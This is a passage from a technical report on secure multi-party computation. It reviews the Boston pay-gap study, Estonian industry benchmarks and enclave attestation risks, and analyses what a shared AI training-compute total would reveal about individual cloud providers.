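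The University also withholds the masked total until at least five employers have submitted, because a total of very few figures reveals too much about each one. The University's software enforces this minimum, but the cryptography would work just as well with two employers. Lapets and colleagues did not calculate how much a total from five or more employers might reveal, and suggested differential privacy for later work.

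### Non-disclosure agreements and wrong numbers

MPC was attractive partly because it should have made the lawyers' worries unnecessary. *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*, a later paper on the project, lists as one benefit that an outside organisation can help with the analysis without taking on extra liability. Even so, some employers refused to take part until the University and the Council signed non-disclosure agreements covering the data.

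Lapets and colleagues point out that these agreements protected data with no meaningful content. The danger is that the University and the Council might combine their data. The researchers therefore suggest that contributors would gain more from a new kind of contract, a "non-collusion agreement" with civil penalties that a court could enforce. Such a contract would not make collusion technically harder, and an employer would have to discover the collusion before it could sue.

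Employers can also make ordinary mistakes. If one types an extra zero, the total is wrong, and no one can find the error by looking through the submissions. The researchers' web page, which looks like a spreadsheet, therefore highlights suspicious entries before an employer submits them. An employer that discovers a mistake later can replace its data by submitting again before the session ends. Sessions usually last two weeks, according to Himmelsbach and colleagues.

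These measures catch honest mistakes but not plausible false figures. Lapets and colleagues assume that contributors submit valid data.

### Participation and changes since 2016

About 40 employers took part in a first collection in 2015, but no report was published from it. The Boston Women's Workforce Council's *Gender and Racial Wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers* gives participation for the four reports that followed. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) adds the figures for 2025.

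| Report | Employers | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 69 | 112,600 |
| 2017 | 114 | 166,000 |
| 2019 | 123 | 140,000 |
| 2021 | 134 | 156,000 |
| 2025 | 101 | 125,000 |

Participation grew quickly at first but has since fallen. In 2025, the number of employers was a quarter below its 2021 peak, and the number of employees was a quarter below its 2017 level. The study covered about 11% of the area's workforce in 2016, 16% in 2017 and 11% in 2025. Participation is voluntary, and even in 2017 little more than half of the companies that had signed the pledge took part. Using MPC got the collection started but was evidently not enough to keep every employer contributing.

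Himmelsbach and colleagues, who interviewed people at both organisations in 2023, report that the design had not changed in principle and needed little maintenance. Most of the known changes concern ease of use. In *From Usability to Secure Computing and Back Again*, Qin, Lapets and colleagues (2019) compared the original web application with an improved version, and used MPC to collect the usage data as well.

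Accounts differ on who receives the result. In the 2016 protocol, the Council computes the final totals and the University never sees them. *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts*, a 2025 Boston University article, instead describes an independent third party that adds up the masks and sends their total to the University, which then computes the result. The mathematics is identical and individual payrolls are just as well hidden, but the University learns the totals. The article may describe a real change or may be imprecise.

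Himmelsbach and colleagues also write that participating businesses receive a private ranking of their pay gaps against those of other participants. The 2016 protocol could not have produced such a ranking, because it only computes sums. They may mean that an employer could use the published totals to see whether its own gap was above or below average.

The two parties also look less separate in practice than in the design. Boston University's 2026 article describes the Council as an organisation housed at the University. If the Council still holds the masks, the two bodies that must not collude are housed at the same institution. This does not suggest that they have ever pooled their data, but an employer that relies on the separation would want to know whether they also share managers, computer systems or technical staff.

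### The 2025 results

According to Boston University, women in the 2025 data earned on average 88 cents for every dollar men earned. This 12-cent gap was down from 21 cents in 2023 and was the smallest since the Council began collecting data. With performance pay and other cash compensation included, the gap fell from 30 to 18 cents. The gap between white employees and employees of colour widened over the same period, from 27 to 31 cents.

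Part of the improvement came from promotions and appointments, which raised the proportion of women in executive positions by 7%. Another part came from a large fall in men's pay, while women's pay stayed fairly stable. Men's average performance pay dropped by 40% in two years. Neha Gondal, the sociologist who analysed the results with the Council's staff, said the researchers could not tell from the data why men's pay had fallen and women's had not. She suggested that employers look into the question in their own organisations.

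With a trusted collector, an analyst could have checked whether a few large employers accounted for the change. Employers join and leave between rounds, so average pay can fall because a bank with high bonuses drops out, even if nobody's pay is cut. An analyst can't tell from the totals alone whether pay was cut or the group of employers changed. The researchers could ask for more detailed totals in the next round, but they can't ask new questions of the old submissions because they have to choose every calculation before a session begins. The Boston University team told the Future of Privacy Forum's audience that this limit also protects contributors, who can see what the system will compute before they decide to take part.

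A compute statistic would have the same weakness. If the industry's training total doubled in a quarter, the published figure would not show whether all providers had grown or one had won an enormous contract. The providers would have to agree in advance on any breakdown that might distinguish these cases, and each additional figure would reveal more about them.

### The Massachusetts reporting law

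Massachusetts began a much larger collection under *An Act Relative to Salary Range Transparency*, which the governor signed in July 2024. Employers with at least 100 employees in the state must send the state a copy of the workforce report they already file with the federal government. Private employers file annually and public bodies every two years. An employer that fails to file receives a warning the first time, a fine of up to $500 the second time, and a fine of up to $1,000 the third.

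Boston University presents the law as an extension of the Boston approach to the whole state, and the same researchers handle the analysis. But the state collection does not hide individual filings from the government. Employers must submit complete copies to the state secretary, who must pass them on to the Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development. Employers upload them to the secretary's website as PDF or image files, according to the office's *Workforce Data Reporting FAQs*. The law exempts the filings only from public-records requests.

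The University's researchers see them too. The Massachusetts Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development's *2026 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report* (2026) says in its methodology that they kept the files in a restricted room, on computers that had never been connected to the internet. They extracted the numbers with text-recognition software and corrected large errors by hand. They used MPC only after that, for the analysis, and then applied differential privacy to the published tables. The office's *2025 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report* (2025) describes the same sequence for the first year.

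In Boston, the employer's browser masks the data before sending it. In the state collection, by contrast, the government and the University act as a trusted collector, and MPC protects the figures only later, during the analysis. This may limit the damage if someone breaks into one of the machines at that stage, but employers still have to trust everyone who handles the original files.

The researchers could clean up the data because they had access to the filings. Of the 2,294 submissions with private-sector data in 2026, they could extract numbers from 1,962, of which 1,526 covered Massachusetts organisations. They found duplicates and forms in the wrong format. They also compared the entries in each table with its row and column totals, and reviewed every discrepancy of more than 20 people. An MPC system could run some of these checks automatically, but it would not let anyone open a puzzling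 form to see what had gone wrong.

The 1,526 forms cover about 760,000 employees, six times as many as the voluntary Boston study. That is still only about 37% of the Massachusetts employees covered by the federal reporting rules, so a legal duty with small fines did not get every employer to file. Private employers' filings also contain no pay data, because the state law copies the federal form, which no longer asks for it. The state collection therefore cannot yet measure the private-sector pay gap, which the Boston system was built to measure.

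### Boston employers and cloud providers

The Boston study shows that organisations with confidential figures will use MPC when they want a joint total and nobody will take responsibility for holding the data. It also shows that ordinary office staff can use the technology. Cloud providers would find the computation easier, but they would lack most of the conditions that made its weak assumptions acceptable in Boston.

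The most obvious difference is the number of participants. Every published Boston report combined figures from at least 69 employers, and Boston could still publish after losing 33 employers between its 2021 and 2025 reports. A hyperscaler statistic might have five contributors, the minimum the Boston software accepts. If one of them withdrew, the University's rule would block the result.

Employers in Massachusetts vary greatly in size. In the 2026 state data, organisations with at least 2,500 employees accounted for 46% of the reported workforce. But a large hospital or bank in the Boston study is only one of about a hundred contributors, which average about 1,200 employees each. There are far fewer cloud companies, and Amazon's share of the infrastructure market is more than six times Oracle's, according to Synergy Research Group. A total across these companies would reveal a good deal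 about the largest of them, and a small provider's figure could be too small to change the rounded total.

Lapets and colleagues could also rely on the University and the Council having no motive to look at the inputs. Neither competes with the employers, who work in many different industries and would gain little from one another's salary totals. Cloud providers are direct rivals, so if they ran the computing servers themselves, they would have strong commercial reasons to look at one another's inputs. A neutral operator would have less reason, but rivals or foreign intelligence services might try to bribe or hack it. Quarterly figures are also more useful to a competitor than the Boston study's pay totals, which appear every two years.

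Cloud providers have a clear technical advantage over the Boston users. The Boston researchers gave up stronger protocols mainly because their users could not run servers, stay online or identify themselves cryptographically. Cloud providers do all three as part of their business. With a fixed list of members, they could use a protocol secure against malicious parties and divide the Council's role among several organisations. Lapets and colleagues note that contributors would then need only one of those organisations to be honest. The providers' engineers could also inspect the software and run their own copy instead of trusting the code a web page delivered.

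Even technically skilled participants need a method that their decision-makers understand. Lapets and colleagues say the simplicity of their protocol gave employers the confidence to take part, and Himmelsbach and colleagues found that explaining it took more effort than running it. A cloud company's lawyers and executives would also have to approve the scheme, and an elaborate protocol would give them more to question.

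The stakes are also higher with compute statistics than they were in Boston. A leak in Boston could embarrass an employer or help employees sue over unequal pay. A leak of training compute could harm a provider's customers as well as the provider, and bring in competition authorities. One bad payroll among a hundred may shift an average slightly, but one large provider's error could reverse the trend in the whole series, and governments might base policy on it.

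Boston's employers also had a public pledge to honour, and they could contribute to a good cause without anyone blaming them individually for the result. Cloud providers have made no comparable pledge. Some might join to prevent a law requiring them to hand over their individual figures, but a government willing to pass such a law could follow Massachusetts and collect the figures directly.

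## Whom the participants must trust

To contribute its figure to a published total, a cloud provider can give it to a trusted collector, send it into a secure enclave (a hardware-protected area of a processor), or split it among the servers of an MPC protocol. All three options require the provider to trust someone, just as the Boston employers trust two organisations not to collude. A provider would want to know who could read its figure, who could falsify the total, and what a thief would gain from breaking into one machine.

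### The case for a trusted collector

A trusted collector is the simplest arrangement. Once a quarter, five providers would each send one number to an accounting firm or a statistics office, where an analyst would add them up. The providers would have one contract to negotiate and one organisation to hold responsible, and they would not have to explain secret sharing to their boards.

The analyst could also check the numbers for errors. If a provider reported 30 units one quarter and 300 the next, the analyst would notice, call the provider and perhaps find a misplaced decimal point. The analyst could ask for the records behind a figure, or discover that an owner and a reseller had both counted the same chips. The researchers in Massachusetts cleaned up the workforce filings in this way, but an MPC system can run only the checks its designers planned. For a statistic that governments might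 act on, an accurate total may matter more than perfect secrecy.

Cloud companies listed on a stock exchange already show secret figures to outside auditors before they publish their results. A collector could keep the figures on a computer that never connects to a network, as the Massachusetts researchers did, and delete them once the total is published. Liu and colleagues add that MPC offers little to parties who all trust the same administrator or cloud company, because they could let it run the whole calculation.

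The drawback is that the collector's staff can read every figure and could publish any total they liked. A provider could check only that the total was at least as large as its own figure. Anyone who broke into the collector's computer or bribed an analyst would get every provider's figure (40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 in the five-provider example), along with those from any earlier quarters still on file.

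### Enclaves and forged attestations

A secure enclave runs the collector's job as a program that nobody can observe. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains how enclaves, also called trusted execution environments (TEEs), work. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so even an administrator with full control of the operating system sees only encrypted data. When the program starts, the processor computes a short fingerprint of the code, called a measurement, and signs it with a key that belongs to that chip. The manufacturer's certificate confirms that the key is genuine. The signed report is called an attestation.

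For a compute total, each provider would read the code of the program that adds the figures and calculate its fingerprint. It would then request an attestation, check that the fingerprint in it matches, and send its figure over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The program could check the inputs at nearly full speed, release the total and erase the rest.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a similar pilot by the privacy-software group OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. It aimed to test an AI model on a confidential dataset without either side seeing the other's material. An old public model and five rows of biology data stood in for the confidential material. Both sides inspected and approved the code, which then ran in an enclave in Microsoft's cloud. The process took 28 minutes, but transferring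 the data, running the test and returning the result took only 71 seconds. The participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run, and cloud providers would also have to agree on this under any of the three arrangements.

Enclaves have a poor security record. Manufacturers designed them mainly to resist hostile software, and Gloria Z points out that someone with physical access to the machine can attack in other ways. Main memory sits on separate chips, so an attacker can attach a device to the wires between memory and processor and record the traffic. The processor encrypts that traffic, but in predictable patterns, which can help an attacker extract keys. Other attacks need only software. Spectre and Foreshadow exploit the way processors run instructions ahead of time, Plundervolt alters the chip's voltage to cause calculation errors, and CounterSEVeillance infers secrets from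 the chip's own performance counters. Manufacturers can patch many such flaws, but Liu and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove every leak of this type from a modern processor.

These attacks matter most when they expose an attestation key. According to Gloria Z, anyone who has such a key can in principle sign a valid report for any program without possessing the chip. A thief could set up an ordinary computer, sign a report stating that it runs the approved adding program, and wait for the providers to connect. Their software would accept the signature and send the figures to the unprotected machine. A chip manufacturer could do the same without stealing a key, because it issues the certificates. Providers could reduce the danger by accepting attestations only from one named machine in a guarded room and rejecting any with outdated firmware, but someone with a key taken from that machine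 could still deceive them.

A genuine attestation can also mislead if the measurement omits important settings. Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits strongly emphasized settings that the measurement did not cover when it audited WhatsApp's enclave design. Suppose the adding program refuses to release a total of fewer than five providers' figures, but reads that minimum from a settings file outside the measurement. The operator could change the minimum to one and obtain a single provider's figure without changing the measurement.

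Hyperscalers have a particular reason for caution because some of them make or host the enclaves. If the calculation ran in a Nitro enclave, which Amazon designed, the other providers would rely on Amazon for the hardware, the building and the certificate. In the OpenMined pilot, Microsoft and Nvidia ran the services that checked the attestations. Trask and colleagues note that anyone could run such a service, but the participants would have to trust whoever did.

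### When a server cheats

With additive sharing across three servers, a thief who copied everything on server 1 in the five-provider example would find 512, 117, 904, 631 and 289. These numbers are useless without the shares on both of the other servers.

The basic protocol protects the accuracy of the total less well than the secrecy of each provider's figure. It assumes that the servers are semi-honest. If the operator of server 1 announces a sum of 463 instead of the correct 453, the published total rises from 100 to 110. Nobody can detect this, because any number from 0 to 999 is equally plausible as a server's sum. The operator can do this without knowing any provider's figure, and so could an intruder on that server.

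A protocol with malicious security would catch the change. One common method tags every secret number with the product of that number and a secret key. The servers hold shares of the key, so none of them knows it. Suppose they work modulo 997 and the key is 321. Tags add up just as the figures do, so a total of 100 must come with a tag of 100 × 321 = 32,100, or 196 modulo 997. To raise the total to 110, the operator of server 1 would also have to raise the tag by 10 × 321, which is 219 modulo 997. Without the key, its chance of guessing that amount is one in 997. Real systems use such large numbers that a correct guess is practically impossible. The servers must also commit to all their shares, including those of the key, before any of them reveals one. Otherwise the last server to reveal its shares could adjust them to pass the check.

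The tags double the number of shares, and each tag requires a secret multiplication because no server may see the figure or the key. De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025), who tested many MPC protocols, write that high overhead still limits the use of MPC, especially when it must withstand malicious parties. A compute total would need only five extra multiplications a quarter, plus checks on those multiplications, so overhead is no reason for cloud providers to accept the weaker guarantee.

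A lighter option is to detect cheating afterwards. Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues describe a way to convert any semi-honest protocol with an honest majority into one that detects misbehaviour after the run. The providers could hold back the total until that check was complete. The check would help less against a leak, because a rival would already have read the leaked figure.

Even the strongest protocol cannot detect operators who follow every step and later exchange their shares privately. A tag also does not show whether the figure a provider submitted was true.

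### When a server quits

Cryptographers also classify protocols by how many servers may be corrupt. An honest-majority protocol is secure as long as more than half of the servers follow it, so with three servers it tolerates one corrupt server. A dishonest-majority protocol is secure even if all but one are corrupt. For plain sums, additive shares are enough to keep the figures secret from any two of three servers. To multiply secret numbers, servers with an honest majority need only ordinary arithmetic and a few messages. Without that majority, they need heavier cryptography, usually in a preparatory phase before the figures arrive.

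An honest majority can also allow the group to finish when a server fails or reports a false value. In the example with Shamir's scheme and a threshold of two, servers 1, 2 and 3 reported 994, 891 and 788 modulo 997, three points on a straight line. A fourth server would have reported 685. Suppose server 2 falsely reports 900. With only three servers, the recipient can see that the points do not form a line but cannot tell which is wrong. With four, the other three points still line up, so the recipient can discard the false one and recover the total of 100. The threshold of two that allows this correction also weakens secrecy.

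No protocol can both keep the figures secret from a dishonest majority of servers and guarantee a result if that many servers quit. With five servers, for example, finishing after any three quit would require the remaining two to have enough information to complete the calculation alone. Three colluding servers would then have enough information too, and they could apply the same method to a single provider's figure.

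Protocols for a dishonest majority therefore let any server stop the run, which cryptographers call an abort. A server can do this even after learning the answer. If servers 1 and 2 announce 453 and 944 first, the operator of server 3 can add its own 703, learn before anyone else that the industry total is 100, and then report a hardware fault. If the group intends to publish the total anyway, the operator gains an advantage of a few days at most, and the others can run the protocol again without that operator.

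The table compares the arrangements. Both MPC rows assume additive sharing across three servers.

| Arrangement | Who could read one provider's figure | Who could falsify the total | What one break-in yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted collector | The collector's staff | The collector's staff | Every figure on file |
| Secure enclave | Anyone who defeats the hardware, forges an attestation or hides a flaw in the program | The same people | Scrambled data, or every figure if the enclave itself fails |
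| MPC, semi-honest security | All three operators together | Any one operator | Random-looking shares, and the power to alter the total |
| MPC, malicious security | All three operators together | All three operators together | Random-looking shares, and the power to stop the run |

The entries for MPC are correct only if a different person really controls each of the three servers. The Estonian technology industry's experience shows that this condition can easily fail.

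### The Estonian technology firms

The Estonian Association of Information Technology and Telecommunications (ITL), the trade association behind the Estonian benchmarks, wanted fresher figures than the government's annual report, which was already half a year out of date when it appeared. ITL first planned to collect the figures itself, remove the company names and sort each indicator separately. But its board, made up of the leaders of competing firms, would have had access to everything. *Deploying secure multi-party computation for financial data analysis*, by Bogdanov, Talviste and Willemson, describes the MPC system that ITL adopted instead in 2011.

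Cybernetica, which makes Sharemind, the MPC software that ITL used, was one of the three members that hosted the servers. The other two, Microlink and Zone Media, both sold cloud and hosting services, and a case study on the Sharemind website presents their rivalry as an ideal safeguard against collusion. Bogdanov and colleagues write that members were chosen as hosts because they would benefit from the results, knew how to run a server, and would not collude, since they were entering their own data and wanted to keep it private.

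That last reason does little to protect members without a server. A host's wish for privacy gives it a reason to guard its own figures, but each host held shares of every member's figures, and the hosts could have pooled the shares of one rival's figures without pooling the shares of their own. Members without a server were relying on the hosts' rivalry and reputations.

In practice the separation hardly existed, because the servers shared an administrator. The hosts provided their servers for free and wanted to do as little work as possible, so they let the administrator set up all three and regularly run the computations. The Sharemind protocols were secure only if the servers were semi-honest and no more than one was corrupt. Giving one person access to all three went well beyond that limit. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge the problem and write that in future every host should maintain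 its own server.

Development was just as concentrated. Talviste (2011), in *Deploying secure multiparty computation for joint data analysis*, lists the web form, the analysis programs, the system's deployment and the user manuals among his contributions. In the manual for members, he wrote that none of the three hosts would see their figures. This was correct about the protocol, but he did not mention the shared administrator.

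ITL invited 29 companies to the first round. By the original deadline, only seven had completed the form for all of 2010, and only four had completed the form for the second half of the year. After two extensions, those numbers rose to 17 and 12. Eleven companies had completed both forms, so 18 of the 29 took part.

During the second round, Bogdanov and colleagues surveyed the members and received 12 replies. Seven respondents said they had submitted their data because of the explanation of the security measures, and five said they would have submitted it anyway. Eight had read the material on security, and eight were willing to supply at least one more indicator, such as average salaries. Bogdanov and colleagues say the sample is too small for statistically significant conclusions. Both answers to the question about security presuppose that the company had submitted data, so the survey cannot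 show whether MPC persuaded any of those that stayed away. At most, it suggests that a promise of cryptographic protection can bring in some hesitant firms. It is weaker evidence about the protection they received, because their confidence rested on a description that left out the administrator.

The servers kept their shares after the first report, whereas the Boston system fixes every calculation in advance. When ITL's board later asked for ratios such as added value per employee, the developers could compute them without going back to the companies. They also used company identifiers stored with the shares to compare the 11 firms that had completed both forms. But if all three servers had run a suitable program, they could also have used the stored shares to compute results about a single company. Cloud providers that kept shares for later use would need every operator to refuse any calculation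 the group had not approved.

One company could not find its own labour costs in the published list, although its other five figures were there. A trusted collector could have looked up the company's entry, but the developers could only confirm that all three databases contained one. Talviste thought the company's representative had probably forgotten the number he typed, and planned to let members save a copy of their entries in the next round.

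The next Estonian project separated the servers properly. Researchers wanted to link tax and education records to find out whether students who worked were slower to graduate. Talviste reports that the Ministry of Finance's IT centre, the Estonian Information System Authority and Cybernetica each ran a server on their own premises. The Tax Board agreed to upload its records only after an audit of the code, according to a Sharemind presentation.

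### Rivals, auditors and regulators as server operators

With so few contributors, every cloud provider could run its own server. Provider A would split its 40 units into five shares, keep one and send one to each of the other four. Nobody could then rebuild A's figure from the shares without A's cooperation, so A would not have to trust an outside operator to keep it secret. This would have been hard for the ITL members, because most of the more than 60 companies would have had to maintain a server, but it is a small job for five hyperscalers. Any provider could still block the result by going offline. The providers would also need malicious security, because each could alter the total and might have a motive to do so.

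Giving servers to only three of the five providers would be a poor compromise because the other two, most likely the smallest, would depend on their three largest rivals not to pool shares. Liu and colleagues argue that large cloud companies would operate servers honestly because evidence of misconduct would hurt their reputations more than the stolen data would benefit them. But their argument concerns outside customers, such as banks and hospitals. A hyperscaler would gain more from a direct competitor's training figures than from a hospital's records, and a private exchange of shares leaves little evidence.

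Some providers may prefer outside operators, especially if smaller cloud firms join later and cannot all run servers. An accounting firm is used to confidential data and professional secrecy, but may earn large fees from some of the contributors. A university, as in Boston, has little commercial interest in the figures. Apple and Google, though rivals, both relied on outside operators to aggregate statistics from the Covid-19 exposure-notification system they built for their phones. ISRG, the non-profit behind Divvi Up, ran one of the two servers, and the US National Institutes of Health ran the other. *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* (Geoghegan, 2022) describes the project.

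A regulator could also run one of the three servers. It would see only random numbers unless the other two operators cooperated or a court ordered them to hand over their shares.

Operators with opposing interests are a better choice than operators who are merely separate. In the Danish sugar-beet auction, the farmers' association ran one server, the company that bought the beets ran another, and the research project that supplied the technology ran the third. The farmers and the buyer had opposing interests in the price, so neither had much reason to help the other read the bids. For a cloud statistic, the providers, a representative of their customers and an outside body such as a university might each run a server. The customers' representative would want to keep its members' training plans from the providers' rivals, and the outside body would have little use for either side's secrets.

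Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022) surveyed existing systems in *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* and found that those with properly separate operators had been hard to set up. Meta needed months to bring each new advertiser into an MPC system for measuring advertising. ISRG had to debug software jointly with organisations that released and deployed it in different ways. The Estonian hosts avoided such trouble by sharing an administrator, and busy operators of a quarterly statistic would be tempted to do the same.

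### Buildings, software and keys

Using separate operators adds little protection if all their machines are in one company's data centre. According to Talviste, the Danish electricity-auction service Energiauktion.dk ran its MPC servers in Amazon's cloud. Renting each of three servers from a different cloud provider is safer, but a contributor with none of the servers in its own building would still depend entirely on its rivals.

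An outside operator can avoid the clouds altogether. Liu and colleagues suggest colocation centres, which supply space, power and network connections while customers bring their own servers. The centre does not control the software, but its staff could still open a server and attach a device to its memory. Liu and colleagues propose either guards hired by each operator or cages that detect tampering and erase the data, though nobody has yet built such a cage for this purpose. A compute total needs so little processing that an office computer in a locked room would do, and operators could disconnect it between quarterly totals.

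Software can undo the separation even when the buildings are secure. Dauterman and colleagues describe a developer who rents machines from several clouds but keeps the administrator password for all of them. Anyone who steals that password controls every server. A developer who can send updates to all the servers has similar power, because one altered update could copy each share to an outside address.

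One proposal is to run each server inside an enclave and use attestation to show which program it runs. Each server also keeps an append-only log of program versions, and a provider can compare the logs to detect an unexpected update. The servers should use enclaves from different manufacturers so that one hardware flaw does not expose everything. A forged attestation would then do far less harm than in a single-enclave system, because the attacker would obtain only one set of random-looking shares. *CoVault* (2022), an analytics system, also combines MPC with enclaves.

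This approach shows which code is running but not whether the code is harmless. Dauterman and colleagues exclude programming errors and hidden backdoors from their guarantees. They suggest that developers of very sensitive systems might give up the ability to send updates. For a quarterly total, the providers could agree on a version before each run and refuse changes until the run ended. If the code were public, each provider could compile it and check that the result matched the program on the servers. Adding and checking a few numbers takes little code, so two teams could write separate versions for different servers. An error or backdoor in one version would then be unlikely to affect all the servers.

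The keys need the same separation as the servers. In the Danish auction, all the encrypted shares sat in one central database, and each of the three operators held the private key for its own shares. An IT contractor who backed up all three keys could have decrypted every bid, even though the servers belonged to different organisations. Each operator of a cloud statistic should therefore create its key on its own equipment and keep it out of any key-storage service that a contributor runs. The providers should also generate the random numbers for their shares themselves. In Estonia, members' browsers collected random data from the three servers to start this process, which was reasonable for office staff using a web form but is unnecessary for a cloud company.

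## What the total reveals and what colluding firms can learn

The published total reveals something about the contributors' figures, even if every server operator is honest and the computation is secure. This is called output leakage. A participating provider can learn more than an outsider because it already knows one of the figures, and colluding providers know several.

Server operators who pool their secret shares break the protocol and could read every provider's figure, even if nobody ever published a total. Collusion between contributors is a different problem because they can follow every step of the protocol, wait for the total and subtract their pooled figures from it. No protocol can prevent this, since even an ideal trusted party could not.

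### What a coalition learns by subtraction

Call the published total T, and suppose that some of the contributors form a coalition and add up their own figures. They can then calculate

T − sum of the coalition's figures = sum of everyone else's figures

Colluding firms can subtract their own figures from the total to learn the sum of the other firms' figures, but they learn nothing else about those figures. If the other firms' figures were different but had the same sum, the total would be the same, so the colluding firms could not tell the two cases apart. The messages in a secure protocol reveal nothing more.

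When only one firm is outside the coalition, subtracting the coalition's figures from the total gives that firm's figure. In the five-provider example, A to E trained 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 units, for a total of 100. If B, C, D and E pool their figures, they get 60 and know that A trained 40. If A, B and C pool theirs, they get 85 and know that D and E trained 15 between them. They can't tell how the 15 divides, but since neither figure can be negative, neither can be more than 15.

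The coalition can't learn more by submitting false inputs. *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (Baccarini, Blanton and Zou, 2022) proves that what attackers learn from a sum does not depend on the numbers they enter. If B submits 50 instead of 30, the total rises from 100 to 120, but B then subtracts 50 instead of 30 and still gets 70 for its four rivals.

### Whether market shares stay hidden

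The total lets each contributor calculate its own market share and the combined share of its rivals, even though nobody publishes the individual contributions. Provider A, for example, divides its 40 by the total of 100 and learns that it holds 40%.

B can learn more by subtracting its own 30 units from the total, which leaves 70 for A, C, D and E together. If B can estimate C, D and E together as 30 plus or minus 3, it knows that A trained 40 plus or minus 3. Because the total is 100, A's market share is between 37% and 43%. B's estimate of A has the same error as its estimate of the other three, so B can estimate the output of A, its largest rival, without any information about A itself. It can instead study the smaller firms through analysts' reports, chip purchases and the customers it has competed for.

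An error of 3 may be optimistic, since public estimates cover chip ownership and not training. If B's estimate of the three smaller firms could be wrong by 10 units, A's figure could be anywhere from 30 to 50. B might still know more than it did before publication.

If B finds partners, it has less to estimate. The table shows what different coalitions could work out about A's 40 units in two cases, when their estimate of the remaining firms is wrong by at most 10% and when it is wrong by up to 100%. In the second case, they know almost nothing about those firms.

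| Coalition | Left to estimate besides A | A's figure, 10% error | A's figure, 100% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | C, D and E (30) | 37 to 43 | 10 to 70 |
| B and C | D and E (15) | 38.5 to 41.5 | 25 to 55 |
| B, C and D | E (5) | 39.5 to 40.5 | 35 to 45 |
| B, C, D and E | nobody | exactly 40 | exactly 40 |

Small providers are harder to single out. To estimate E's 5 units, B would have to estimate the combined figure for A, C and D, which is 65 units. A 10% error in that estimate would be 6.5 units, more than E's entire figure.

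So market shares stay hidden only from people who have no figure of their own and no good estimates of anyone else's. The other contributors are best placed to work out a provider's share, and they are the people providers most want to hide it from. The largest provider is the most exposed, and so are its customers if one or two of them account for most of its training.

### Why five contributors can protect as little as two

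Lapets and colleagues did not calculate how much protection Boston's minimum of five employers gives. Baccarini and colleagues later did, using entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. They divide the contributors into attackers, a target and "spectators", who are neither. Only the spectators' figures hide the target's, because the attackers can subtract their own. If all the figures come independently from the same bell-shaped (normal) distribution, the attackers' uncertainty about one target falls by

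½ log₂((n + 1) / n) bits

where n is the number of spectators. With a distribution fitted to real salaries, five spectators kept the loss below 5% of the original uncertainty, and 24 kept it to 1%. Five spectators, one attacker and one target make seven contributors. A group of only five has three spectators, and the formula gives a loss of about 0.2 bits. If an attacker's estimate of the target had a standard deviation of 10 units beforehand, it would have one of about 8.7 afterwards. For the Boston employers this is a small loss.

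It would be much larger for cloud providers, whose figures vary in size and are easy to predict. Suppose B's estimate of A again has a standard deviation of 10 units, but B can estimate the sum of C, D and E with a standard deviation of only 3. A similar calculation shows that the total reduces B's uncertainty about A from 10 to about 2.9, even though this group also has five members and three spectators, because the spectators' combined figure adds so little uncertainty.

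The protection is even weaker when two firms dominate. Suppose A trained 48 units, B trained 47, and the other three trained 5 between them. B subtracts its own figure from the total of 100, so it knows A trained at most 53. Even if B's estimate for the three small firms is wrong by 100%, the error is only 5 units, about a tenth of A's figure. This group satisfies Boston's minimum, yet A has hardly more protection from B than if they were the only two firms. *Statistical disclosure control in tabular data* calls this an "internal attack with dominance" and warns that it can occur in a group of five if one value is very large.

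The actual market is closer to the original example than to this extreme one. If Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave were the contributors, they would account for about 39%, 28%, 24%, 6% and 3% of their combined total, based on Synergy Research Group's market shares for the third quarter of 2026. The split for AI training alone could be more uneven.

Statistics offices have long had this problem with figures for industries that contain only a few large companies, so they don't rely on a minimum number of contributors alone. *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, written by Linehan and Dineen for Ireland's statistics office, lists a dominance rule and a p% rule alongside the minimum. The dominance rule blocks a total if one or two contributors supply too much of it. The p% rule tests how closely a rival could estimate the largest contributor's figure.

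American statisticians set out the mathematics in the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005), a guide for federal agencies that the committee has since revised as an online toolkit. Its chapter *Methods for Tabular Data* explains that a coalition containing the second-largest contributor can estimate the largest one's figure most accurately. If the largest is safe from that coalition, everyone else is safe too. A total is unsafe to publish if

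q × (sum of all figures outside the coalition, except the largest) < p × (largest figure)

Here q is the percentage error in the coalition's estimate of the remaining firms, and p is the smallest percentage error the office will accept in the estimate of the largest firm. The ordinary p% rule sets q at 100.

With p at 20 and B as a coalition of one, the left side in the five-provider example is 100 × 30 = 3,000 and the right side is 20 × 40 = 800, so the total is safe. If B can estimate the three smaller firms to within 10%, the left side falls to 10 × 30 = 300 and the total becomes unsafe. When A and B trained 48 and 47 units, the total is unsafe even with q at 100, because 100 × 5 is less than 20 × 48. Whether the total is safe for the original five firms therefore depends on how much they know about one another. That knowledge is hard for a scheme's designers to judge and is likely to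 grow over time.

A statistics office can see the figures and apply the rule before publishing. With MPC nobody sees the figures, so the servers would have to find the two largest by secure comparisons and test the rule on hidden numbers. *Methods for Tabular Data* also advises agencies to keep p and q confidential, because a user who knows them can infer more about a withheld figure. Providers that inspect the code of an MPC system would normally see both values. If the servers withheld one quarter's total, every contributor would learn that a provider had become too dominant.

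### More contributors, rounding and delay

The most natural remedy is to add contributors, which works well in industries with many similar firms. *An Enhanced Approach to Cloud-based Privacy-preserving Benchmarking* (Becher, Beck and Strufe, 2018) reports that the software company SAP's benchmarking service compares production costs in groups of up to 300 companies. The cloud market does not have 300 large providers, and adding small ones does little to protect the largest. If ten new firms joined the five-provider group with one unit each, B would have to estimate 40 units instead of 30. With an error of 10%, B would place A between 36 and 44, a range barely wider than before.

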